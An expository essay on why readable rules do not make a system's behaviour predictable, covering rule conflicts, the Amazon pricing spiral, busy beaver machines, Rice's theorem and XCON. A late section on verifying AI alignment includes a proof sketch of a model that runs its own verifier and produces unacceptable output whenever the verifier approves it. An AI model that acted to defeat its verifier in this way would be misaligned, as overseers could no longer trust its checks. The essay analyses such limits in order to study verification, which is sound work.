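# Whether readable rules and inference steps make a system's overall behavior predictable

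## What it means to read a system and what it means to predict it

A symbolic system is a computer program that applies explicit rules to explicit statements, both in a form that people can read. A statement might be "account 17 holds 6,000 dollars" or "lines A and B are parallel". A rule has the form "if these conditions hold, do or conclude this". Each inference step applies one rule to add or change a statement, and a run of the program is a chain of these steps. Engineers have built such systems for medical diagnosis, mineral exploration and financial management, and home-automation apps run on the same principle.

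Such programs are appealing because nothing in them is hidden. A patient reader can go through the rules one at a time, and the program can log every step. Whether someone who has read the rules knows what the system will do depends a good deal on what "knowing what it will do" means.

### Three rules for a bank

Baralis and Widom, in *An Algebraic Approach to Rule Analysis in Expert Database Systems* (1994), work through a small set of rules for a bank's database. Three of them, in plain English:

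- *bad-account*: if an account holds less than 500 and earns more than 0% interest, set its rate to 0%.
- *raise-rate*: if an account earns more than 1% but less than 2%, set its rate to 2%.
- *SF-bonus*: when the bank has more than 1,000 customers in San Francisco, add one percentage point to the rate of every San Francisco account that holds more than 5,000 and earns less than 3%.

The program looks for a rule whose condition holds, carries out the rule's action, and repeats until no condition holds. A condition counts as holding only if it matches data that was not there at the last check, so *SF-bonus* does not fire repeatedly for the same thousand customers.

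Suppose the bank's 1,001st San Francisco customer opens an account with 6,000 dollars at 1.5%. Both *raise-rate* and *SF-bonus* apply. If the program runs *raise-rate* first, the rate rises to 2%, and *SF-bonus* then raises it to 3%. If it runs *SF-bonus* first, the rate rises to 2.5%, which is too high for *raise-rate* to apply, so it stays there. The customer earns 30 dollars a year more or less depending on which rule the program runs first.

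The three rules don't determine which one the program applies when several could apply. That depends on the program's conflict resolution, the procedure for choosing among them, so someone who has read only the rules has not read the whole system. Some programs also use search, which means trying many possible sequences of steps to find one that reaches a goal, such as a proof or a winning position. If ten steps are possible at every point, there are a million different sequences of six steps, and a reader who knows every rule still has no quick way to tell which one the program will end up with.

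### Cases, properties and traces

People who say they can foresee what a system will do may mean different things. Predicting a case means saying what the system will do on one given input without running it, for instance that the new customer will end up at 3%. Predicting a property means establishing that something is true of the system's behavior on every input. Tracing means following, after a run, the steps that led to its result.

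The bank's rules show that it can be possible to prove a limit on a system's behavior, or to trace a past result, without being able to predict a particular result. Nobody can predict the new customer's rate without the conflict resolution procedure. Yet it is easy to prove that no account starting below 4% will ever reach 4%, whatever order the rules run in, because one rule sets rates to 0%, another sets them to 2%, and the bonus adds one percentage point only to rates below 3%. A log showing "*raise-rate*, then *SF-bonus*" completely explains a rate of 3% but doesn't help predict the next customer's rate.

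Baralis and Widom looked for two properties in sets of rules. A set terminates if processing always stops, whatever the data, and it is confluent if the final state never depends on the order in which the rules run. Their program checks, for each pair of rules, whether the action of one could make the condition of the other newly true, and if so draws an arrow from the first to the second. If the arrows form no loop, the rules must terminate. For example, the program draws an arrow from *raise-rate* to *bad-account* but not back, because *bad-account* sets the rate to 0% and *raise-rate* applies only to rates between 1% and 2%. For confluence, the program checks whether the rules in every pair can swap places without changing the result. *Bad-account* and *SF-bonus* pass because no account holds both less than 500 and more than 5,000.

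The test is conservative, so it can fail two rules even when their order makes no difference. *Raise-rate* and *bad-account* fail it, although an account with 300 dollars at 1.5% ends at 0% whichever rule runs first. A pass guarantees that order doesn't affect the result, but after a failure the programmer still has to check the rules involved.

One can hardly ever establish a property of a system by predicting enough individual cases. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, include prediction in their definition of an interpretable model, requiring that a user be able to work out its outputs correctly by simulating its decisions. They point out that nobody can check this input by input, since even black-and-white images of ten by ten pixels have 2<sup>100</sup> possible versions, about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>. They also hold that predicting outputs is necessary but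 not enough, because a user may match a model's answers while having the wrong idea of how it reaches them.

Arguments about readable systems often confuse these abilities. One argument is that "every decision comes with a full log, so we know what the system will do", which infers prediction from tracing. A pessimist might argue that "nobody can say what it will do next, so nobody can vouch for it", which assumes that people who can't predict individual cases can't establish the system's general properties either. The bank's three rules are enough to show that neither conclusion follows.

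### Turing on surprise

The idea that explicit instructions leave no room for surprise is older than the electronic computer. In 1843, Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, "has no pretensions to originate anything". Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, considered a variant of her remark, that a machine can never take us by surprise, and replied, "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency." He explained that he did not calculate enough to know what to expect, or calculated in a hurry and took risks.

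Turing thought the objection rested on a fallacy to which philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone. They assume that as soon as a mind has a fact, it also has all the fact's consequences. He considered this assumption often useful but false. People who make it come to believe that there is no merit in merely working out consequences from data and general principles.

*What got lost in translation*, a 2021 commentary from the University of Birmingham, calls it "peculiar" to turn a point about originating into a point about surprise. That seems fair as a reading of Lovelace, since a program that originates nothing can still surprise its author if the author has done the arithmetic badly. But surprise is what matters for prediction, and the argument there does not depend on Lovelace.

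Turing's reply has a limit. If surprise comes from too little calculation, more calculation should remove it, but the amount needed varies. Sometimes a line of algebra is enough. Sometimes there is no known way to get the answer in fewer steps than the program takes, and a person who works through all those steps with a pencil is running the program slowly rather than predicting its result. And some questions about programs are undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm answers them correctly in every case.

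Turing also described the opposite situation, in which people can observe a system's behavior but not its rules. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number. But he expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what went on inside it and still be able to predict its behavior to some extent. People may therefore be able to read a system without being able to predict it, or the reverse.

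### Two booksellers

It can take very little calculation to get from rules to a startling result, as a case from April 2011 shows. A researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's lab looked on Amazon for a spare copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic of developmental biology. Fifteen used copies started at $35.54, while the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91.

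Amazon lets outside sellers set their prices with algorithms that take other sellers' prices into account (The Register, *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m*, 2011). In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) worked out how two sellers' algorithms were pricing the book by reloading its page for days. Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

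Each rule makes sense on its own. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to offer the lowest price by slightly undercutting its competitor. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not have the book. With its long record of good customer ratings, it could hope that some buyers would pay extra for a seller they trusted, and it would have needed the higher price to cover buying the book elsewhere once an order came in.

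Together, the rules multiply bordeebook's price by 1.270589 × 0.9983, or about 1.2684, each day, so a price of *p* becomes *p* × 1.2684<sup>*n*</sup> after *n* days. The price doubles roughly every three days. Starting at $135, it passes $23 million on the fifty-first round, after about seven weeks. Bordeebook's price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on April 18. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97, as its rule required.

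Anyone with both rules could have predicted the price on any given day. They could also have predicted that, from any starting price, prices grow without limit if the product of the two factors is greater than 1 and shrink toward zero if it is less than 1. Even an outsider who saw only the prices could have traced how they changed. But nobody looked at both rules, since each seller presumably knew only its own.

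A forecast based on rules holds only while the rules stay the same. Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found the price back up to $237.19 on April 23. The old factors would have raised bordeebook's price from $134.97 to about $171, then $217, then $275, but never to $237.19. Probably one of the rules had changed or somebody had stepped in again.

Reading all the rules is not always enough to predict a system's behavior either. *SHACR* (Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan, 2026) describes an apartment with three automations. One runs a robot vacuum on a schedule. Another sets a "somebody is present" flag when the motion sensor in the entrance detects movement. The third unlocks the front door in the daytime whenever that flag is on. When the vacuum crosses the entrance during the day, it triggers the sensor, which turns on the flag and unlocks the door of an empty apartment. This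 happens because the vacuum can set off the motion sensor, a fact about the apartment that appears in none of the rules.

They propose also recording such facts in a graph that links each device to whatever it physically affects. The path from vacuum to door can then be found before anyone switches the system on. They tested this on 203 rules from 70 apartments, using a language model to spot conflicts, and scored it with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed conflicts and false alarms. The same model scored 0.59 without the graph and 0.79 with it, and adding a few worked examples raised that to 0.95. The graph helped a lot, but a score of 0.79 still means many mistakes for a system that controls a door lock.

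### What passes from parts to whole

Some properties of single steps carry over to everything built from them, and truth is the standard example. If the starting statements are true, and every rule leads from true statements only to true ones, then the last statement is true, however long the chain and whatever the order of its steps. Turing noted that a logical system permits a very large number of steps at each stage, and that the choice among them makes the difference between "a brilliant and a footling reasoner" but doesn't affect whether the reasoning is sound. A program that chooses badly may therefore run for hours without proving anything of interest, but whatever it does prove will be true.

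If a condition holds at the start and every possible step maintains it, it holds forever. Computer scientists call such a condition an invariant. Truth is one example, and the 4% ceiling on the bank's interest rates is another. If both booksellers had capped their prices at 200 dollars, that would also have been an invariant, but Eisen remarked that neither algorithm had a built-in sanity check.

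Finding an invariant requires looking at the whole system. In a comment on *Composition*, a paper for a 1997 symposium, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport discusses mutual exclusion, the guarantee that two processes never use the same resource at the same time. He thinks it "rather silly" to try to deduce this from facts about each process in isolation. The proof instead requires finding an invariant of the entire system and then showing that each process's actions maintain it. The processes can be checked one by one, but only after someone has thought of the right condition, which must cover all of them together.

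Knowing how long each step of a program takes is not enough to predict how long the whole program will run. For example, one procedure starts with a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Each step is nearly instant, but the procedure takes 10 steps from 26 and 111 from 27. Whether it stops for every starting number is the Collatz problem, which was still open when *Operational methods in semantics* (2025) used it to show that proving termination can be hard even for a very short program.

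Two sets of rules that each terminate may not terminate when merged. The best-known example is due to the computer scientist Yoshihito Toyama. In its simplest form, one system has a single rule, which turns copy(0, 1, *x*) into copy(*x*, *x*, *x*). Alone it must stop, because *x* cannot be both 0 and 1, so the rule cannot apply again to its own result. The other system turns choose(*x*, *y*) into either *x* or *y*, and it must stop because every step makes the expression shorter. If the combined system starts with copy(0, 1, choose(0, 1)), the copying rule produces three copies of choose(0, 1). If the first then becomes 0 and the second becomes 1, the original expression is back, and the loop can repeat forever. *Inductive-data-type Systems* prevents this by excluding rules that, like the copying rule, make extra copies of a variable. Such guarantees usually restrict what the rules can express.

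When rules deal in likelihoods, even the meaning of a single rule can depend on the other rules in the system. Heckerman and Horvitz (2013), in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, examine the supposed advantage that one can add or delete a rule without affecting the others. The text of the other rules does stay the same, and strict deductive rules such as "parallel lines do not intersect" also remain valid whatever else one adds, short of an outright contradiction. Designers applied the same idea to rules such as "if E, then believe H somewhat more", with a number for how much more, but it does not hold for them.

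Their example is an urn that contains either one white and two black balls or two white and one black. A person draws two balls without putting the first one back, and the second is black. How strongly this favors the mostly black urn depends on the first ball. If both mixtures were equally likely to begin with, seeing that the second ball is black raises the probability of the mostly black urn from two thirds to certainty when the first ball was black, and from one third to one half when it was white. The rule "if the second ball is black, believe in the mostly black urn" is easy to read, but no single number attached to it can be right in both cases.

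The purpose of each part does not carry over to the whole system either. Booksellers want to sell books, but the two pricing rules together produced a price no one would pay. The vacuum, the presence flag and the lock all served the resident's convenience until their combination left the door open. Communications of the ACM's *Risks Relating to System Compositions* notes that security policies can contradict one another when combined, and that certificates for each component of an aircraft do not simply add up to one for the aircraft. The column also quotes an old remark that a program nobody has specified cannot be incorrect and "can only be surprising", which is why an audit needs a stated property to check.

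The claim is that being able to read every rule and inference step is not enough to predict what the whole system will do. It rests on undecidability, interactions between rules, search, and programs that write their own rules. The AI researcher John Wentworth has made a version of this claim by saying that interpretability does not compose. The hope is that explicit rules at least allow a targeted audit, in which a person or a program checks the system for one stated property, even when nobody can predict the next output. We can test both the claim and the hope on real systems by asking whether anyone could have predicted a single output, whether anyone could have established a property of all the outputs, and whether anyone could trace a result afterwards.

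## Turing machines with five and six states, and Rice's theorem

The bank's rules were hard to predict partly because a separate procedure chose which rule to run. A Turing machine has no such procedure, since exactly one of its rules applies at each step. It does no searching, and its complete program can fit on an index card. It therefore shows how much a reader can predict when the rules are the whole system.

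Turing described these imaginary devices in 1936 as a mathematical model of computation. The machine works on an endless tape of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, with a head over one of the cells. It is always in one of a fixed number of states, which have letters for names. The current state and the symbol under the head select a rule, and the rule gives the symbol to write, the direction in which to move one cell, and the next state. Five states and two symbols make ten combinations, so a five-state machine is a table of ten entries. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found this one in 1989:

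| State | If the cell holds 0 | If the cell holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to C |
| B | write 1, move right, go to C | write 1, move right, go to B |
| C | write 1, move right, go to D | write 0, move left, go to E |
| D | write 1, move left, go to A | write 1, move left, go to D |
| E | halt | write 0, move left, go to A |

Anyone can read the table in a minute and run the machine with a pencil. From state A on a tape full of zeros, it writes four 1s in its first four steps, then moves left and erases two of them in the next three. It is then back in state A, one cell left of where it began. It halts only if it reads a 0 in state E. This happens at step 47,176,870, after the head has visited 12,289 cells, and neither number is apparent from the table's ten entries.

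### The halting problem

A basic question about a program is whether it will ever stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can answer this for all programs. Any method that works for some programs fails for others, according to a Quanta Magazine article on very long-running machines (2025).

The modern proof is short. Suppose a program H could always determine whether a given program halts on a given input. Then a second program, D, could take the text of any program and use H to check whether that program halts when given its own text as input. D then does the opposite, running forever if H's output is "halts" and stopping if it is "runs forever". When D is given its own text, it halts exactly when H's output is that it doesn't. H is therefore wrong about D, so no such program H can exist. Apart from its copy of H, D is only a few lines long, so the argument doesn't depend on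 D being hard to read.

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó turned the halting problem into a game called the busy beaver. S(*n*) is the largest number of steps that any *n*-state Turing machine takes before halting when it starts on a tape of zeros. If such a machine is still running after S(*n*) steps, it will run forever, so a program that could compute S(*n*) for every *n* would solve the halting problem for machines that start on a tape of zeros. That version of the problem is also undecidable, so no such program exists.

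People can still find particular values of S. S(1) is 1, S(2) is 6, S(3) is 21 and S(4) is 107. Radó called the four-state case "entirely hopeless at present" in 1963, and Allen Brady published a proof of the value in 1983. In 1990 Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove that S(5) is 47,176,870.

### Rice's theorem

The logician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that undecidability extends from halting to almost every question about what programs do. A program computes a partial function, which assigns an output to every input on which the program halts and nothing to the others. Let P be any set that contains some but not all of the functions programs can compute. Then no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's function belongs to P.

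Suppose a bank wants to know whether a set of readable rules for handling transfers will ever pay money into a blocked account. For any Turing machine M and input *w*, we can write a rule base R in two parts. The first part has one rule for each entry in M's table, such as "if the state is A and the current cell holds 0, write 1, move right and go to state B". These rules run M on *w* whatever transfer a customer requests. The second part is a single rule, "if M has halted, pay money into a blocked account".

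R pays the blocked account if M halts on *w* and never pays it if M runs forever. A checker that gave the right answer about every rule base could therefore be used to determine whether any M halts on any *w*. Turing proved that no general method can do this, so no such checker can exist. A person can understand every rule in R and still not know whether the bank will lose its money.

The same construction proves the theorem for any P. If the function that never gives an output is not in P, some program G must compute a function that is. We can then write a program that takes an input *x*, runs M on *w*, and afterwards runs G on *x*. If M halts, the new program computes the same function as G, which is in P. If M never halts, the new program never gives an output, so its function is not in P. Deciding whether the new program's function is in P would again decide whether M halts. If the function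 without outputs is in P, the same argument works for "not in P", and an algorithm that decides one of these also decides the other.

Rice's theorem covers only semantic properties, meaning properties of what a program computes. Whether a program has more than 100 states is a question about its text, and a computer can answer it by counting them. It can also check whether a program stops within a thousand steps on a given input by running it for that long. Facts about the text can settle some questions about behavior too. For example, if no rule in a rule base contains a payment action, the rule base will never pay a blocked account. A checker that rejected every rule base containing a payment action would never pass a dangerous one, but it would reject R even when M runs forever and R is harmless.

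The theorem also concerns a single algorithm that must work for all programs, which people often forget when they apply it. For any one program, the answer is yes or no, and someone may be able to prove which. For any finite collection of programs, a complete list of correct answers exists, even if nobody knows what it contains. There are finitely many five-state Turing machines, and their list has been stored on disk since 2024.

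### Every five-state machine

*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online collaboration, mostly of people without academic posts, proved that S(5) is 47,176,870. The table for a five-state machine has ten entries, and each can take 21 forms (20 combinations of two symbols, two directions and five next states, plus a halt), so there are 16,679,880,978,201 possible tables.

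Most of these differ only in ways that don't matter. The collaboration's program therefore starts with an empty table and runs the machine until it reaches a missing entry. It then makes a copy of the table for each way of filling that entry and continues with each copy. If a machine's first rule keeps it moving right forever in state A, the program never fills the other nine entries, and this one machine stands for about 794 billion tables. The program also skips mirror images and machines that differ only in the names of their states. This left 181,385,789 machines.

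Each machine then went through a series of deciders, programs that answer "halts", "never halts" or "unknown". A decider that can answer "unknown" does not conflict with Turing's result or Rice's. The numbers settled at each stage were very uneven:

| Method | Machines settled |
|---|---|
| Running the machine and looking for a loop | 175,373,810 |
| Closed sets built from short stretches of tape | 6,005,142 |
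| Closed sets built from repeated blocks | 6,577 |
| Closed sets described by finite automata | 40 |
| Running the machine for up to 47,176,870 steps | 183 |
| Converting it to a machine with a known proof | 24 |
| Individual proofs | 13 |

Most machines either stop early or soon repeat themselves, sometimes with the repeating pattern shifted along the tape. For most of the others, the deciders searched for what the collaboration calls a closed set. This is a set of configurations (state, head position and tape contents) that includes the starting configuration but no halting one, and that no step leads out of. If such a set exists, the machine never halts. Membership in the set is an invariant, like the 4% ceiling on the bank's interest rates. The set may include many configurations that the machine never reaches, which helps because a larger set can be much simpler to describe.

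The last 13 machines needed individual proofs because their invariants were too intricate for the deciders. All but one of the closed-set methods describe their sets with finite automata, which read the tape with a fixed amount of memory and so can't compare quantities that grow without limit. Five of the 13 store three numbers on the tape as rows of symbols and would halt if a certain linear relation among the numbers failed. Another five run two binary counters and would halt if a counter overflowed again while the machine was recovering from the previous overflow. One machine counts in Fibonacci numbers at both ends of its tape and would halt if the two counts got out of sync.

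Skelet #17, the machine that took longest to settle, updates a list of whole numbers and would halt only if the first two were 0 and all the rest even. The checked proof that this never happens is almost 7,000 lines long. Skelet #1 eventually enters an ordinary loop that repeats every 8,468,569,863 steps, but only after about 5.42 × 10<sup>51</sup> steps. A complete and accurate record of its first trillion steps would give no sign of what it eventually does.

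The two machines take their names from the nickname of Georgi Georgiev, whose program had left 43 five-state machines unsolved in 2003. Others found his result hard to confirm because the program was 6,000 lines of undocumented Pascal. Brady had settled his last four-state machines by studying long printouts of their runs until he was satisfied that none would stop. Such doubts don't apply to the five-state proof, because a proof checker, Coq, has verified all of it, including the enumeration. According to *TMBR* (2026), BusyBeaverWiki's monthly research digest, contributors finished translating the proof for a second checker, Lean, in July 2026, and did most of the translation with the AI model Claude.

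Anyone can now look up whether a given five-state machine halts on an empty tape. Finding the answers took far more than reading the machines' tables. Contributors studied pictures of the machines' runs, guessed at patterns and then tried to prove them. Blanchard and colleagues compare the strangest machines to deep-sea life, which people find only by exploring. One machine counts in Fibonacci numbers, though nobody designed it to, and a reader would have a hard time noticing this from the ten entries in its table.

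### Six states

A sixth state adds two entries to the table. In June 2025 a contributor who goes by mxdys found a six-state machine that halts after more than 2↑↑↑5 steps. Here 2↑↑*n* means a tower of *n* twos, each the exponent of the one below, so 2↑↑4 is 2<sup>2<sup>2<sup>2</sup></sup></sup>, or 65,536. The number 2↑↑↑5 is also a tower of twos, and its height is the value of a tower of 65,536 twos. Aaronson recalls in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that the record from 2022 was a tower of fifteen tens, which is tiny by comparison.

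No computer could ever run this machine until it halts, but people can still predict that it will. Contributors worked out rules that each cover a great many of the machine's steps at once, and Coq verified the proof based on them. Turing's remark that he was surprised because he calculated too little fits this machine only if "calculating" includes finding a proof, since working through the steps faster would not have helped.

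Finding S(6) itself would require determining whether each six-state machine halts. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* records 608 machines as still undecided on October 30, 2026, or 1,303 counting equivalent machines separately. The lower figure was 1,064 at the end of July. It fell from 964 to 797 in September, and BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) for that month attributes much of the progress to the growing use of AI solvers.

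One of the remaining machines is Antihydra, which contributors singled out in June 2024. Its behavior amounts to simple arithmetic on two numbers, stored as rows of 1s. The first, *n*, starts at 8 (its row always contains *n* − 4 ones), and the second, a counter, starts at 0.

- If *n* is even, replace it with 3*n*/2 and add 2 to the counter.
- If *n* is odd and the counter is above 0, replace *n* with (3*n* − 1)/2 and subtract 1 from the counter.
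- If *n* is odd and the counter is 0, halt.

The first few rounds are easy to do by hand:

| *n* | 8 | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40 | 60 | 90 | 135 | 202 | 303 | 454 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 12 | 11 |

Antihydra halts if the sequence ever contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones, which looks very unlikely. If odd and even numbers came up like heads and tails, the counter would rise by half a point per round on average. Let *q* be the chance that it ever drops to one below its present value. Half the time it does so at once, and otherwise it rises by two and must then drop by three, so *q* = ½ + ½*q*<sup>3</sup>. The relevant solution is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618, and each additional point on the counter multiplies the chance of halting by this factor. Blanchard and colleagues give the chance as 0.618 to the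 power of 1,073,720,885, or about 10<sup>−224,394,395</sup>, which corresponds to a counter that has already passed a billion.

Yet whether Antihydra runs forever is still an open problem, even though anyone can calculate the next round of this twelve-entry program and trace every earlier one. Its numbers follow fixed rules rather than chance, so a probabilistic argument can mislead. The collaboration knows of machines that provably never halt, although a poor probabilistic model gave them a 100% chance of halting. Antihydra's rules also resemble those of the Collatz problem, which mathematicians have been unable to solve for decades.

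Larger machines can be designed to encode famous problems. A 25-state machine searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes and halts if it finds one, so determining whether it halts would settle Goldbach's conjecture of 1742. In September 2026 Joseph Shunia published a 120-state machine that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of the primes, is false, so any proof of the hypothesis would prove that the machine never halts.

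A given system of axioms can't always prove whether a particular machine halts. One 748-state machine goes through every proof in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the standard foundation of mathematics, and halts if it finds a contradiction. If the theory is consistent, the machine runs forever, but a theorem of Kurt Gödel's implies that the theory can't prove this. In September 2026, a Twitter user working with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found a machine of this kind with 387 states, and within eight days had reduced it to 256. But people designed these machines to be unprovable, and a company that writes rules for bank transfers has no reason to build one.

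### From Rice's theorem to AI

Several researchers have concluded from these theorems that nobody can verify advanced AI. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, imagine a judge function that takes an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. They ask whether a verifier algorithm could determine, for every AI model, whether the judge would return "true" on all inputs. Since an AI model is a program, Rice's theorem rules this out for any judge whose standard some programs meet and others fail. They also adapt Turing's argument by describing a model that contains a copy of the verifier, runs that copy on the model's own code, and produces an unacceptable output if the verifier reports that the model's outputs are all acceptable.

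Their formal sketch has a gap. It uses a program that computes an acceptable function if M halts and an unacceptable one if M does not. But the program can't do anything else while it waits for M to halt, so if M never halts, it gives no output. The sketch therefore works only if giving no output counts as unacceptable. If it counts as acceptable, the program must instead compute an unacceptable function when M halts, as in the proof above. The gap is easy to fix and doesn't affect their result.

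Melo and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion than their title suggests. They stress that the impossibility holds for an arbitrary model, one supplied without any information about how it was made. Developers can instead start from components that provably have the desired property and combine them only by operations that provably preserve it, so that the whole system has the property too. Truth carries over from one inference step to the next in the same way. But this approach depends on finding operations that preserve the property, and simply merging parts may not be one, as Toyama showed with two rule systems that terminate separately but not together. Melo and colleagues describe the same difficulty in AI. A neural network without loops always finishes after a fixed amount of arithmetic, but an agent that calls the network repeatedly until it produces a stop signal may never finish.

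A common reply to all such arguments is that real computers have finite memory, whereas a Turing machine's tape is endless. This is correct in principle, because a computer with *m* bits of memory has only 2<sup>*m*</sup> possible memory contents. If it receives no new input and runs for more than 2<sup>*m*</sup> steps, it must have repeated itself and will never halt. Melo and colleagues answer that checking one computer would take a much bigger one, which would need a bigger one still to check it. That overstates the memory needed, since one can detect a loop by running two copies of the program, one at twice the speed of the other, and waiting until their contents match. But the wait can be extremely long, because even 300 bits of memory have about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> possible contents, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

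Melo and colleagues propose building only AI systems that are certain to halt, for example by using a counter that stops them after a fixed number of steps. If the inputs also have a fixed length of *L* bits, one can in principle run the system on all 2<sup>*L*</sup> of them and put every output before the judge. The question is then decidable, but answering it is usually still infeasible in practice. With inputs of 64 bits, about eight typed characters, a computer that tested a billion per second would need 585 years. Melo and colleagues accept this, and also that a system certain to halt may still behave badly.

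As an easier alternative, they suggest running the judge on each output and replacing anything unacceptable with a harmless default. The guarantee then holds however the model works inside, provided that both the model and the judge always halt. In the bank example, refusing any payment to a blocked account would be enough, whatever the other rules conclude. The rule base R would then provably never pay the blocked account, and nobody would have to know whether M halts. The difficulty is then in writing the judge. Recognizing a blocked account number is trivial, but nobody knows how to write a function that recognizes every harmful piece of advice.

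In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that considering only finite machines does not avoid undecidability. He concedes that anyone can check a single finite system in principle by going through all its states. But he argues that a safety guarantee for a general AI must cover every finite configuration it might take on, and he cites a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950, by which no algorithm can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether the statement is true in all finite structures. He adds that even a single finite system can have too many states to check in practice, as with chess, which has about 10<sup>44</sup> positions. In the worst case, such checks are PSPACE-hard, or at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and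 unlimited time.

Like Rice's theorem, Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a single method that works for all statements, but it leaves individual statements open to proof. For example, a three-line argument shows that no bank account starting below 4% ever reaches 4%, in a database of any finite size. A property can also be easy to establish when the number of states is huge. It follows from the rule for how bishops move that a bishop that starts on a white square stays on white squares in all 10<sup>44</sup> positions. Worst-case results apply to methods that must handle every possible question, but an auditor usually has a particular one.

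Gumbau Mezquita sums up his results for fixed systems by saying that no verifier can always be right, approve every safe system, and be fast all at once. This seems right, and it is an obstacle for, say, a regulator who has to judge whatever programs companies submit. But designers of verifiers have long been willing to leave some safe systems unapproved. Baralis and Widom's test for rule sets rejects some harmless ones, and the busy beaver deciders can answer "unknown". Developers who want approval can rewrite their program until it passes, supply a proof with it, or use a restricted language in which the question always has a computable answer.

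He goes further with systems that modify themselves, proving that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can tell for every program whether its next modification will preserve a given property. He concludes that one can certify a system's lasting safety only if the system eventually stops changing what it computes. The theorem holds, but the conclusion does not follow from it. Suppose, for example, that the property is "gives an answer to every input", and that each new version runs the old one, loops forever if the old answer is 0, and otherwise returns the old answer plus 1. This modification rule meets the theorem's conditions, since it turns a program that always answers 0 into one that never answers. But a program that always answers 1 will become one that always answers 2, then 3, and so on. It never stops changing what it computes, yet it is easy to prove that every version answers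 every input.

A self-modifying system could also reject any change without a proof that the property will still hold. It would miss some harmless improvements, since no method finds a proof for every one, but it would never need to solve the undecidable problem. Rice's theorem has no bearing on whether anyone could state the right property for a powerful AI system or find the proofs quickly enough to be useful.

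Gumbau Mezquita also doubts that one AI system could supervise another, because he thinks a supervisor weaker than the system it checks can inspect only part of its behavior. The five-state proof suggests otherwise when the stronger party has to supply evidence. For 40 of the machines, the checked proof contains finished descriptions of closed sets rather than a program that searches for them. Contributors found these sets by brute force or, in the hardest cases, built them by hand, with around 50 states in each half of the automaton. Coq only has to confirm that each set includes the starting configuration, that no step leads out of it, and that it contains no halting configuration. This is a routine calculation even where finding the set took people months.

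## XCON, a rule base that became hard to change

People collect busy beaver machines because they are hard to predict, but a company that pays for a rule base wants a program that does useful work and that its staff can follow. Around 1980, many researchers thought rules were ideal for this. One program they took as a model was MYCIN, a Stanford University program that advised doctors on infections. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of a 1984 book on the project, explains that MYCIN's designers meant each rule to be a piece of knowledge that people could use, understand or modify "independently of other rules". If rules were independent in this way, anyone could understand a large rule base by reading one rule at a time, and a programmer could correct a rule without thinking about the rest.

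Heckerman and Horvitz showed that this claim fails for rules that use likelihoods. The claim can be tested without likelihoods on R1, a program that configured computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), because R1's rules either apply or don't. DEC called the program XCON and used it for years while it grew from a few hundred rules to more than six thousand. Unlike the two booksellers on Amazon, DEC's programmers could read every rule in the system.

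### From an order to a computer

DEC let customers choose their own parts, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. A typical VAX-11/780 had about 90 components, chosen from 420. Before a factory could build one, somebody had to check that the order was complete and work out where every part went. About a fifth of orders were incomplete. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, count three failed attempts to automate this job before R1. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began work on R1 in December 1978, and DEC was using it regularly by January 1980.

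The job was hard because it involved many small constraints. *R1* (McDermott, 1980) gives the example of backplanes, the frames that circuit boards plug into. A box holds five small backplanes, and a large one can usually replace two of them. It can't replace the second and third, because different regulators power those two positions and all the boards in a backplane must draw on the same regulator. Much of this knowledge existed only in the heads of DEC's experts. By April 1980 the program had 772 rules. McDermott had extracted 480 of them from the experts, and the others did general chores such as counting parts and printing the results.

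He wrote R1 in a rule language called OPS4, and his group rewrote it later that year in the next version, OPS5. A program in either language has a set of rules and a working memory. R1's working memory holds statements about the order and the parts already in place. The program repeats a cycle of three steps. In matching, it finds every combination of a rule and a group of statements that satisfies the rule's conditions. In conflict resolution, it picks one of these combinations. Finally, it carries out that rule's action, which adds, changes or deletes statements and so affects what matches in the next cycle. McDermott (1980), in a shorter paper also titled *R1*, reports that an average order took 1,056 cycles.

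Here are two of R1's rules for power supplies, slightly simplified:

- *supply*: if a module of any type is in a cabinet, the cabinet has space for that module's power supply, and a power supply is available, put the power supply in the space.
- *supply-with-regulator*: if a unibus adaptor is in a cabinet, the cabinet has space for its power supply, and a power supply and an H7101 regulator are both available, put the power supply and the regulator in the space.

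A unibus adaptor is one type of module, so both rules match when the program has to power one. OPS then selects the rule that matches all the same statements as the other and at least one more, on the assumption that it suits the situation better. Here that rule is *supply-with-regulator*. After it runs, the space is full and *supply* no longer applies. A person who had read only *supply* would wrongly expect it to handle modules "of any type", including adaptors.

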